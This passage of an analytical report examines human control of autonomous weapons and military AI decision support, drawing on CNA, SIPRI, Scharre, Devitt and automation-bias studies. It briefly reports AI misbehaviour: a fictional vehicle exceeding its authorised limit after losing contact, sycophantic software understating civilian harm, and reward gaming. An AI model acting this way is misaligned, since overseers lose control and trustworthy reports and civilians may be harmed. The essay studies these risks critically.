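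Other questions in the same dimension suggest technical limits. A timer can switch off the system's autonomous functions, and a geofence can do the same when the system leaves its permitted area. Commanders can also divide a large area into smaller ones with uniform conditions and give each its own specially programmed system. Just before an attack, the system could compare what it senses with the planning assumptions and abort if they differ. This check works only for changes the sensors can detect, so it might stop an attack on a street that has filled with people but not on a house where a family has taken shelter in the cellar.

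Time and area limits require a plan for what the system does when it reaches them. A drone whose time has run out still has to land, and it can hurt people if it crashes. The CNA list therefore includes whether a disabled system can return safely to a chosen place. It also covers targets that move. If an operator verifies a tank in open country and the tank then drives into a village, the system needs a rule for whether to continue the attack. Stopping at the boundary is safer for the villagers, because nobody has assessed the risk to them.

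### Limits that replace part of human judgement

Boulanin and colleagues provide a way to combine such limits. They want users of an autonomous weapon to have "reasonable certainty" about its effects, because the surroundings trigger the weapon. They sort the ways to achieve this certainty into three types of control.

Controls on the weapon limit the types of target it may attack, where and when it may operate, and the size of its effects, and they include mechanisms that shut it down when something goes wrong. Controls on the environment keep civilians away, for example with warnings, barriers and exclusion zones. Controls through human-machine interaction let people supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off.

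A person who sets limits for an autonomous weapon judges many possible attacks in advance, whereas a person who approves every attack judges one target at a time. The limits are meant to prevent any attacks that the person has not judged acceptable. For instance, an officer might conclude from aerial pictures that every tracked vehicle in a certain valley will be an enemy tank for the next half hour. Restricting the weapon to tracked vehicles then helps distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the short duration reduces the need to look again. The judgement depends on the quality of the pictures, and it becomes much harder to defend if the weapon may also attack lorries or search the next valley.

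Limits on where and when a weapon operates cannot fully replace human judgment. An officer watching the area could notice that a tank crew wants to surrender, or decide to spare a lawful target. A programmer can program a weapon to hold fire when it detects a white flag, but Boulanin and colleagues point out that it would still lack a person's ability to adapt to circumstances. They also insist that keeping civilians away does not relieve users of their legal duty to judge each attack.

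Landmines show that a strict limit on area does little good without limits on target and time. A mine stays in one place, which is about as strict as a limit on area can be. But an anti-personnel mine reacts to almost anyone who steps on it, and it can remain active for years after the soldiers who laid it have left. Armies put up fences and warning signs, but these did not protect civilians well enough, and a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

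The right combination of limits on the weapon and human supervision depends on the place. Boulanin and colleagues ask how predictable the environment is, how well users can observe and control it, and how much an enemy can interfere. If users cannot keep civilians out, they need stricter limits on the weapon or closer supervision. If an enemy can also cut the radio link, users cannot rely on supervision and need even stricter limits on the weapon.

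SIPRI and the ICRC tested these ideas on fictional scenarios at a 2019 expert workshop and found that no single combination of controls suited every case. In most foreseeable situations, a force would need all three types of control. According to their report, weapons that attack people would probably need human supervision or direct control in all circumstances, while supervision might be unnecessary in a few narrow cases for weapons that attack objects. These conclusions come from legal and operational reasoning, not field trials, so they are more useful for deciding which controls to consider than how strict each one must be.

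### A ship, a city and the deep sea

| | Ship's missile defence | Armed drone over a city | Armed undersea vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Fast objects heading for the ship | Vehicles or people that may look civilian | Mines, submarines or ships |
| Area | Airspace around the ship | A few streets may hold hundreds of civilians | Possibly very large |
| Time | Minutes, if the crew activates it only under attack | Minutes to hours | Days or weeks |
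| Keeping civilians away | Warnings and an exclusion zone | Rarely possible | An exclusion zone for ships, which the vehicle can hardly enforce |
| Supervision | The crew is present but has seconds to react | Possible while the radio link works | Little or none under water |

On the ship, the limits on the automatic mode provide most of the protection for civilians. Few civilian objects fly straight at a warship as fast as a missile, and the crew can activate the automatic mode only when it expects an attack. Human approval of each shot would therefore add little protection in the open ocean. But a crew cannot always assume that the sky is free of civilians. In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Near an air route, the crew would need to keep the automatic mode off more of the time, or restrict it to objects that fly faster and lower than any airliner.

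The same limits on target type, area and flight time protect civilians much less in a city. Fighters and civilians drive the same kinds of cars, so even a narrow target description fits many civilian vehicles. Even a small area contains many people, and more arrive every minute. Shortening the flight from an hour to ten minutes would help little if civilians were in the street from the start. Human supervision is therefore the main safeguard, and a person should examine each target and its surroundings before an attack. If the drone loses its link to that person, it is safer for it to stop searching for targets.

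The undersea vehicle has few civilians around it, but it may operate alone for a long time. Radio signals hardly penetrate seawater, so its operators usually cannot see what its sensors detect or call off an attack. If the area were clear when the vehicle arrived and civilian ships then entered at the same invented rate of 0.1 an hour, about 34 would enter in two weeks. A commander could not count on the area staying empty, so protecting civilians would depend mostly on the choice of target.

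If an autonomous underwater vehicle is allowed to destroy only mines, a mistake is unlikely to kill anyone unless a ship or diver is close to the explosion. Limiting it to submerged submarines protects ferries and cargo ships but not neutral or friendly submarines. If it is allowed to attack surface ships, it has to tell a warship from a merchant vessel or a hospital ship, perhaps by sound alone and weeks after anyone last checked the plan. If it has no link to its operators underwater, it could search for ships, report them when it surfaces, and leave the decision to attack to a person.

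## Supervision, training and command on the friendly side

Human supervision is the main safeguard on a drone that searches a city for targets, because limits on where and how long it operates do little in a crowded street. Before relying on supervision, a commander has to know whether there are enough supervisors, whether they understand what the drone is doing, and whether they can stop it in time. Control may pass from one officer to another during the mission, and somebody has to be accountable for the drone throughout.

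Stumborg and colleagues cover these problems in 164 questions under four dimensions: human-machine teaming, training, command and control, and continuity of legal accountability.

### How quickly a person can stop a system

An operator who wants to stop a system needs time for four things:

intervention time = time to notice + time to judge + time to transmit + time to act

Suppose, with invented figures, that an armed drone starts attacking farm lorries instead of rocket launchers. The operator takes 20 seconds to notice and 15 seconds to decide that the drone is making a mistake. The order to stop takes 4 seconds to reach the drone, which takes 6 seconds to break off. The total is 45 seconds, or 0.75 minutes. At four engagements a minute, the drone carries out 4 × 0.75 = 3 engagements before it stops.

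This operator is on the loop and does everything right, but can only save the fourth lorry.

| Engagements per minute | Before a stop that takes 10 seconds | Before a stop that takes 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One every ten minutes | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 15 |

Supervision is effective in the first row because the operator can nearly always step in before the next attack. In the last row, the operator can limit a disaster but not prevent one. A commander who will tolerate only one more engagement after a fault appears could cap the drone at one engagement every 45 seconds, but the same cap on a ship's missile defence might let missiles through.

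The delay before a human corrects a failing system is central to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), which calls the harm the system can do in that time its "damage potential". This depends on how dangerous the task and the place are, how long correction takes, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. If a weapon waits for approval before each attack, the operator can refuse the next one. If nobody can communicate with the weapon, it may keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition.

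Scharre compares weapons that could all use the same sensor to find enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar the operator already has in mind. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the sensor mistakes friendly radars for hostile ones, the Harpy is more likely than the HARM to come across a friendly radar, though it can destroy only one. A drone that carries several missiles and doesn't need approval to fire could destroy several. If the same drone had to send a picture and wait for approval, the operator could stop it after the first mistake.

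His argument is about the consequences of a failure, but risk also depends on how often failures happen. A weapon that fails very rarely may be safer overall than one that fails often and does little harm each time. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but points out that identical weapons can all fail together. If ten drones in the example above had the same fault, they would carry out 30 engagements in 45 seconds.

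### What the operator has to understand

Judging can be the longest of the four parts of intervention time. Scharre describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the control room had about 2,000 alarms. Automatic safety devices and staff reacted within 13 seconds, but the staff took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. They had the authority and the controls to intervene, but they didn't know what was wrong.

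A sudden handover to a human can be just as dangerous. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot switched itself off. The aircraft was flying normally, and within 11 seconds the pilots correctly identified the loss of speed readings. They then misread the aircraft's behaviour and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre partly blames poor displays and automation whose workings the pilots could not see.

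The CNA questions on teaming include whether an operator who must take over from a failing system will have been engaged enough to understand the situation in time. They also cover whether the system can explain its actions and whether relying on it will erode the skills operators need when it is unavailable.

Some of the proposed remedies create new risks. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether the system can track the operator's workload and hold back unnecessary information. This could prevent overload, but the software would control what its supervisor sees. They also ask whether the system can detect that an operator is too stressed to make a sound decision, and then make decisions that would normally need human oversight. Most operators in combat are under stress, so a stress detector could remove supervision just when a force needs it.

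### How many machines one person can supervise

The CNA list includes whether there are enough operators for the number of systems, but no way to calculate it. Robotics researchers use a simple formula:

machines per operator = time a machine can run alone / time it needs attention + 1

If each machine can run alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 120/30 + 1 = 5 machines. While the first machine runs alone, the operator attends to the other four for 30 seconds each, and then returns to the first.

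Five is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that the operator switches between machines instantly. If the operator needs 10 seconds to recall what each machine was doing, only three machines fit into the cycle. With four, the operator would return to the first one 10 seconds late.

The formula also works only if the machines need attention one at a time. In an attack, all five may need it at once, and the last one waits two minutes while the operator deals with the others. If that machine is the drone attacking lorries, the intervention time rises from 45 to 165 seconds, and the drone carries out 11 engagements before the operator intervenes. Combat can also change the formula's inputs. If each machine can run alone for only a minute and then needs a minute of attention, the operator can handle two.

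The formula also does not measure the quality of the decisions. In thirty seconds, an operator may be able to correct a drone's route but not find out who is inside a house. A force should therefore calculate the number separately for navigation and for decisions about targets, and staff its control room for the lower result.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the Iraq war, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system had the final say over whether to fire, and they still shot down friendly aircraft. In the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, and killed both of its crew. Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The board identified several causes that came together:

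1. The Tornado did not answer the battery's coded electronic challenge, which would have identified it as friendly. Its transponder had probably lost power.
2. The Patriot software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq.
3. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
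4. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

The board described the battery as operating autonomously because it was working apart from its headquarters, not because the software fired by itself. The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and its training had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

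On 2 April another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. US Central Command investigated and concluded that the aircraft had been mistaken for an incoming missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a review of Patriot's performance in 2005. The board criticised the identification equipment, the poor sharing of information between units, and the largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a very low error rate was likely to kill friendly pilots. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

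Several CNA questions match these failures: whether the system's false positive rate is known and acceptably low, whether the system can communicate with every other system whose data it needs, and whether operators are trained well enough to judge when to take control even if the machine does not recommend it.

The missing communications equipment would have been the easiest problem to catch, since anyone in the battery could see that it had not arrived. The broad classification criteria would have been harder to catch, because someone would have had to compare them with Iraq's weapons and the routes of friendly aircraft. Nobody could have used a pre-mission checklist to find out that a particular transponder would fail in flight.

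Answering "no" to these questions might not have saved the Tornado. Iraq was firing missiles at Kuwait, and a commander might have accepted the risk to friendly aircraft to keep the battery running. But the commander would have had a reason to demand confirmation before the crew fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile. Waiting for confirmation would have put the battery at greater risk if the missile was real.

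### Training for the machine's mistakes

The CNA questions on training apply to developers, commanders, lawyers and senior officials as well as operators. They cover whether commanders and users can recognise failures such as data poisoning (an enemy tampers with the training data), concept drift (the world changes until the training data no longer match it) and reward function gaming (the software scores well without doing what its designers wanted). They also cover whether commanders and users know the difference between inductive, deductive and abductive reasoning.

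The Patriot cases suggest that this knowledge is not enough. An operator could define concept drift and still fire at a friendly aircraft because the display labels it a missile. Crews need practice with displays that are sometimes wrong, because if everything labeled a missile in an exercise really is one, they learn that the machine is always right. Instructors should count both the real missiles that crews let through and the friendly aircraft they shoot down.

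Stumborg and colleagues also ask whether the commander's legal staff understand the technology and whether technical officials double-check legal reviews. This matters because a lawyer might approve a procedure that gives an operator 20 seconds to think, believing that "human approval" allows several minutes.

### Who answers after a handover

Accountability is easiest to lose when control changes hands. The Pentagon wants to replace fixed sequences of sensors and weapons with "kill webs", which combine whatever is available at the time. Commanders may not know until the last moment which components will take part in an attack. Stumborg and colleagues therefore want every component to have an accountable person who understands how it works and its risks.

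Suppose a warship's system labels a small boat as hostile at night because the boat is heading straight for the ship. The night officer accepts the label and hands over to the day officer at six o'clock. By then the boat may be drifting with a broken engine, but the day officer inherits the earlier decision and may still see only a hostile symbol on the display.

The conditions for moral responsibility in *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) help in judging how much blame the day officer would deserve for an attack. People must be free to decide, know the circumstances and be able to act. If the day officer was never told why the system had labelled the boat hostile, the second condition is at least partly unmet. The night officer should still answer for accepting the label and leaving out the reason.

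A proper handover would therefore include:

- what the system has identified, on what evidence and how long ago
- who accepted each identification
- which attacks are under way, and which of them the new officer can still stop
- what limits on time, area and targets are in force

If there is no time for this, the officers should postpone the handover. Stumborg and colleagues provide for delaying it until the risk of losing control is acceptably low, and for the system to fall back to a low-risk condition if the handover fails.

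They also ask whether every operator is accountable for the outcome, even one who handled only part of the mission. If so, a sensor operator might be held accountable for an attack they could neither see nor stop. Under Devitt's conditions, it would be fairer for each operator to answer for what they knew and could change, and for one commander to answer for the whole operation.

Differences in rules complicate handovers between allies. The CNA list covers whether both sides understand how they share accountability and whether cultural bias in the training data could affect the system after the transfer. It does not cover how to divide the accountability. If an American crew hands an armed drone to an ally whose rules of engagement require visual confirmation of every vehicle, the ally would have to recheck any targets the Americans approved without that confirmation. The two forces should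 agree beforehand whose rules apply during the transfer and who keeps the records.

### What a system should do when command is lost

Operators can lose control of an autonomous system through a malfunction, a mistake or enemy jamming. Its next actions depend on instructions people gave it earlier. Stumborg and colleagues list several options, each with drawbacks.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main danger |
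|---|---|---|
| Continue the last task | The task is harmless, such as mapping the seabed | The order may be out of date |
| Hold course or circle | The link will probably return soon | The system uses fuel and is easy to hit |
| Return to base | The route back is clear | The enemy may follow it |
| Call for instructions on an open channel | Contact matters more than secrecy | The call reveals its position |
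| Destroy itself | The enemy could capture it | Debris may hurt people nearby |

Planners have to decide separately what the system may attack after the loss of command. The strictest rule in the CNA list forbids any hostile or targeting decision then. More permissive rules allow attacks on individual targets or groups of targets that an authorised operator has already selected. The strictest rule protects civilians best over a city. In the desert, a commander might let a munition finish its attack on a selected tank if the link fails a few seconds before impact, since little is likely to change.

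Operators also need a procedure for regaining control of a system. One question is whether they can verify that it has stopped following its emergency instructions and is obeying them again. An operator who wrongly believes that a drone is back under control may send people into an area where the drone is still a danger to them.

### Mission command as a model for machines

Armies have long had to deal with subordinates they cannot reach. NATO has adopted mission command, a philosophy with roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army. Commanders state the purpose of an operation, the result they want and the risk they accept, and subordinates choose how to achieve that result. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes commanding machines in the same way.

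Proponents of "meaningful human command" argue that "meaningful human control" relies on constant oversight, which slows a system down and gives the enemy a radio link to attack. Under meaningful human command, a person sets the mission and its limits, the machine works out the details, and the people in the chain of command remain accountable.

They illustrate this with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital:

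1. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander chooses a partly covered one and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed.
2. The commander tells it to report if the risk of detection rises above normal limits. If leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time, it must notify the commander and make a recommendation.
3. The vehicle slows down because it is raising dust. This adds 2 to 3%, so it makes the decision itself.
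4. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it has no radio contact.
5. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves this once the message gets through.

Hepworth and colleagues present the fifth step as good initiative because the detour served the commander's purpose of saving the soldier. But by their own account, the vehicle exceeded its limit. A detour like this probably does no harm. If an armed drone relaxed a limit on its targets because it had lost contact and judged that the mission required it, it might kill people nobody had authorised it to attack. Limits on the use of force should therefore stay fixed when communications fail, even if limits on route or speed do not.

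### Whether machines understand intent

Mission command relies on subordinates who understand what their commander wants, and critics doubt that machines can. In a 2020 assessment that Hepworth and colleagues discuss, R. J. Bunker concluded that mutual trust does not apply to machines. He answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and initiative. He thought machines might follow a simple order but would probably be unable to handle the confusion of battle and the moral side of a decision.

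Hepworth and colleagues accept that trust cannot be mutual, since a vehicle cannot trust its commander, but argue that the commander only needs well-founded confidence in what the vehicle will do within set limits. The vehicle needs a working model of the goal and the constraints, not a human kind of understanding. They therefore change Bunker's four mixed answers to "yes", with initiative kept within limits.

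Their fictional vehicle is not evidence for this change, because they wrote the story so that it interprets its orders correctly. They also acknowledge that researchers have not yet defined what it means for a machine to share an understanding, let alone measured it. The reply is convincing for goals that people can express in numbers, such as journey time or detection risk. It is much weaker for an order to avoid excessive civilian harm, because two experienced officers might disagree about what that requires in a particular street.

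People may also credit machines with understanding they don't have. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might think it has bonded with him, when a quirk in its software actually gives more weight to familiar data. Soldiers who believe a machine is loyal may supervise it less carefully.

Unlike a machine, a lieutenant who departs from orders has to answer for it, and knows this when making the decision. This is a good reason to give a machine narrower limits than a lieutenant would get, even if it performs equally well.

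### Recording decisions in advance

Devitt, whose paper introduced the term "meaningful human command", proposes that commanders make important decisions before the mission and record them in an "advance control directive". The idea comes from medicine, where patients can specify which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide.

Devitt's proposal is meant for systems that work too fast or too slowly for human attention. A cyber defence may act faster than anyone can follow, while an undersea vehicle may do so little for days that its supervisor stops paying attention. Commanders would practise in simulations that slow down the fast systems and speed up the slow ones. They could then examine each kind of decision with expert advice, and authorise only the behaviours they are prepared to answer for.

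A directive for the hospital vehicle could have covered the fallen tree. It might allow detours of up to 10% without contact, provided that the soldier's condition is stable and the risk of detection stays within the agreed limit. For longer detours, it might tell the vehicle to return to where it last had a radio link. The vehicle would then not have to decide whether saving the soldier justified exceeding its orders.

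Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Plenty of evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients cannot foresee every situation. She replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that the machine will not deviate from what they agreed. This makes the machine more predictable, but the war can still develop in ways they did not plan for.

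Devitt argues that a commander who received only partial information cannot be fully responsible for a directive. Similarly, a patient's consent carries little weight if doctors withheld important facts. Signing a form that nobody has discussed would therefore do little for accountability. She also wants directives to state what a system will not do. For example, somebody should decide beforehand whether an uncrewed vessel may reveal its position to help a stranded ship.

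Devitt offers a philosophical proposal and leaves the legal form of such a directive to later work. To be useful in an operation, a directive would need at least an expiry time and a list of changes that cancel it, such as civilians entering the area or new rules of engagement. It would also have to specify what the system should do if a cancellation cannot reach it. For a weapon, the safest default is to stop attacking when the directive expires, unless a commander has renewed it.

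## Machine recommendations that a human approves

Decision support systems are for situations in which a person can approve an attack, whereas advance directives are for those in which nobody can. These systems analyse information, rank possibilities or recommend an action, but a person takes the action.

Stumborg and colleagues regard a decision as human once a person has approved it, even when the decision bears on the law of armed conflict. But the person has really decided only if they would have refused a bad recommendation.

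Suppose software recommends striking a warehouse and estimates that two civilians will die, when the real number would be thirty. One officer opens the drone footage, sees people queuing at the door and refuses. Another officer can approve or reject the strike but sees only the estimate. This officer can still decide that two deaths are too many for that warehouse, so the proportionality judgement is partly human, but cannot discover that the estimate is wrong. If both had approved the strike, they would be equally accountable, although only the first could have caught the mistake.

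The CNA list includes whether a system can tell decisions that follow a rule from those that need a value judgement, and ask the operator about the latter. This division is imperfect because the operator's value judgement depends on facts supplied by the machine.

### How a recommendation shapes the choice

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, describes how an attack might go with such software. Analysts receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already in the area. The software suggests a bomb with a larger blast and a higher estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a lawyer then weigh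 that harm against the risk that the target escapes.

People make every choice in this story, but the software shapes each one. It proposes ways to strike the target and may leave out the option of waiting until the target leaves the town. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an article from a Canadian peace research group, cites the legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on "action bias", the tendency to act even when doing nothing would turn out better. A list of only strikes probably makes this bias worse.

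The order in which software lists targets matters because analysts who run out of time never reach the bottom. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that developers might accidentally reward software for recommending low-value targets that are easy to confirm. An analyst who checked the targets near the top one by one could then find that each was genuine, while the important ones stayed further down.

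A high confidence score can mean only that the other labels fitted worse, as with the combine harvester. The memo also describes sycophancy, in which an AI model gives users the answer they seem to want, for instance by playing down civilian harm when a higher figure would hinder the mission. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments with advanced AI models. The memo presents them as plausible in military use but does not document a case.

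The time available is easier to calculate:

time per recommendation = reviewers × length of shift / number of recommendations

In a hypothetical example, ten analysts on an eight-hour shift split 200 recommendations and have 24 minutes for each. If better software produces 4,000, they have 72 seconds. They can no longer review each one carefully unless the force hires more analysts or discards most of the recommendations, even though nobody decided that review should be less careful.

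American experience suggests that armed forces will want to use machine recommendations to save staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that with the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps to identify targets, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. For the same number of targets, each target gets about a hundredth of the staff time. Some of the lost time had gone on collating data, which software does well, so human judgement was reduced by less than staff hours were.

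The best-known claim about rushed approval comes from Gaza. Project Ploughshares repeats reports that Israeli personnel approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds and in practice checked only that the person was male. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect. They say the use of Lavender, the software that recommended the targets, reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, wrong approvals resulted from policy rather than inattentive analysts, and training the analysts would not have changed that policy. A commander who accepts a low confidence level in effect approves some wrong targets before anyone reviews the list.

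### The gap in Directive 3000.09

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that Directive 3000.09, which applies to weapons, does not cover decision-support software even though that software influences who gets killed. They attribute this gap to the assumption that such software preserves human judgement because it does not fire weapons.

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) say the directive mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems, a broader reading than its text supports. Both work at the Pentagon's National Defense University but write in their own names. They share the concern raised in the memo. They expect people to question a system less as it proves fast and consistent, until people give its ranking as much weight as their own analysis.

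Critics of decision support mostly accept that a person gives the final approval, but they question the value of that approval. The Pentagon's public answer, that a human always stays in the loop for critical decisions, doesn't address this criticism.

The law of armed conflict still binds the commander, so the gap is in the requirements for the software and the review. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive to fill it. A named person would be accountable for each engagement, operators would "carefully" review each AI-generated target at every stage, lawyers would review the software as they review weapons, and the system would keep readable records of its reasoning. "Carefully" is about as vague as "appropriate", so a minimum review time or a maximum number of targets per analyst would be easier to enforce, though a fixed minimum could lead to deaths when rockets are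 already in the air.

According to the memo, the defence act for 2026 sets up a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a non-binding political declaration on military AI by October 2024. It urges states to reduce automation bias by training users, but does not specify what the training should cover.

### Experiments on following machine advice

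Automation bias is easier to test than most claims about military AI because an experimenter can give people wrong advice and count how many follow it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) did this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

1. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape, and practised five times with feedback.
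2. In each of ten rounds they saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and gave an answer.
3. In most rounds they then received advice from what the survey called either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.
4. They could keep their answer or change it.

People who knew very little about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with moderate knowledge and experience, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern is consistent with that, but changing an answer is not a mistake when the advice is right. The group with the most knowledge and experience was also small, as only 25 participants answered both of the survey's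 factual questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
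|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful for a commander because it shows how often reviewers accept a wrong recommendation from the machine. Cadets accepted one less than half as often as the public did.

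The study's counting method may be the main reason both groups seem to reject good advice so often in the last row. It counts a participant as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine types of round involved AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds should have included advice. The study analysed 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who was right, heard correct advice and changed nothing would then count as having rejected it.

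The comparison also doesn't show why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets could do the practice task, while the public scored close to guessing, and people who can see the answer for themselves need less advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores. But they surveyed the public in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar, and fewer than half of the cadets they contacted finished the survey.

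Two features of the test probably make the results look better than an army should expect in practice. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst with a ranked target list sees the machine's answer first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, while armed forces would field software that is right far more often. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. A cadet who catches most errors in ten rounds of a survey might therefore catch fewer after approving 500 correct recommendations in a row.

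The test left out errors of omission, in which people miss something because the system raised no alarm. Serving officers and trained operators might also behave differently from cadets.

### Iran Air 655 and the human baseline

The Patriot crews that fired on friendly aircraft trusted incorrect information from the system, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data.

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Crew members reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship, and one reported an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings. The captain had a few minutes to decide and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation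 later found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian signal.

Kahn and colleagues call this a case of algorithm aversion, the habit of rejecting a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement. They write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. The investigation supports only the narrower claim that the system held data pointing to an airliner. The men who called out a falling altitude seem to have thought they were reading the system correctly. They expected an attack, and under stress they interpreted the data as showing one.

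More distrust of machines might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would not have helped Flight 655. A display that clearly showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending would have been more useful, because the ship's crew had to work this out from changing numbers. The CNA list goes further and includes whether a system can refuse an order that violates its programmed version of the law, give its reason, and be overridden by a commander. A warning that the target was climbing would have been a milder version of this idea, though a crew in the middle of a gun battle might still have missed it.

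The case also shows why a tool's error rate should be compared with that of a tired crew without it, which armies seldom measure.

### Machine plans and delegated triage

In 2025, the US Air Force compared battle managers with software from several companies in a series of trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Both received the same simulated problems, such as which aircraft to send against a new target, and produced courses of action.

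The software delivered options in seconds, while human teams took about 15 minutes and produced far fewer. A general involved in the work said in September 2025 that not all of the software's options were viable. After a later trial, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best software's solutions were viable, compared with 48% of those from people working without it.

The service reported these figures itself, and the 97% is for the best product, not the average one. A "viable" plan is one that could work, which doesn't make it lawful or wise. Still, if people under time pressure produce a workable plan only half the time, requiring them to do the planning leads to many unworkable plans. The larger problem is that an officer then has to choose among dozens of plans and cannot examine them all. The software will usually rank them, which brings back the problem of the list.

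Some decisions, such as whom to treat first when there are more casualties than medics can handle, have no correct answer to test against. In 2022 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched a programme called In the Moment that deals with this decision. Experienced medics disagree about it. One may favour the most badly wounded, and another those most likely to survive.

The researchers therefore try to measure the attributes behind a person's choices and build algorithms with the same attributes. Evaluators then review records of decisions without knowing whether a person or an algorithm made them, and say which decision-maker they would trust with the task. This is a sensible way to study delegation, but it measures whether people are willing to delegate, not whether the decisions are good. A medic may well prefer an algorithm that shares their priorities, including the mistaken ones,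 and patients have no say in which priorities it uses.

### Bias in decisions about people

Triage is one of many military decisions that can harm people without a weapon. Stumborg and colleagues give the example of a decision aid that denies a sailor earned pay and benefits. Their dimension on civil and natural rights covers decision aids that affect service members and their families, civilian employees, enemy combatants and local civilians.

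Many of its questions are about a particular source of bias. Suppose the armed forces use software to decide which detainees are safe to release. If the developers train it on past decisions by review boards, it also learns the boards' prejudices (historical bias). If few detainees in the data come from one region, its ratings of people from there will be less reliable (representation bias). A feedback loop can then hide the mistakes. When the software rates a harmless man as dangerous, he stays in detention and nobody learns that he was harmless. But when a released detainee returns to fighting, that counts as an error. Developers who correct only the errors they can see will make the software rate more and more detainees as dangerous.

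Human approval is poorly suited to catching a tool that makes more mistakes about one group than another. In an invented example, a tool that checks housing claims for fraud wrongly flags 90 of 9,000 honest claims (1%) from families without a foreign spouse and 60 of 1,000 (6%) from families with one. The second group makes a tenth of the honest claims but receives 40% of the wrong flags. A clerk who reviews one file at a time finds a plausible reason for each flag, such as a second address abroad, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares the groups.

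Several of the CNA questions provide for such a comparison. They cover whether people representative of those affected review the results afterwards, whether the force curtails a system found to be biased, and whether it checks other systems that use the same data or algorithms. Others concern the affected person, who should know that a machine was involved and be able to challenge the outcome before a human arbitrator. Stumborg and colleagues accept that notifying some criminal suspects is impractical and note that enemy combatants lack many of the listed civil rights. If a detainee is not allowed to see the evidence, a second reviewer could still examine it without seeing the software's score.

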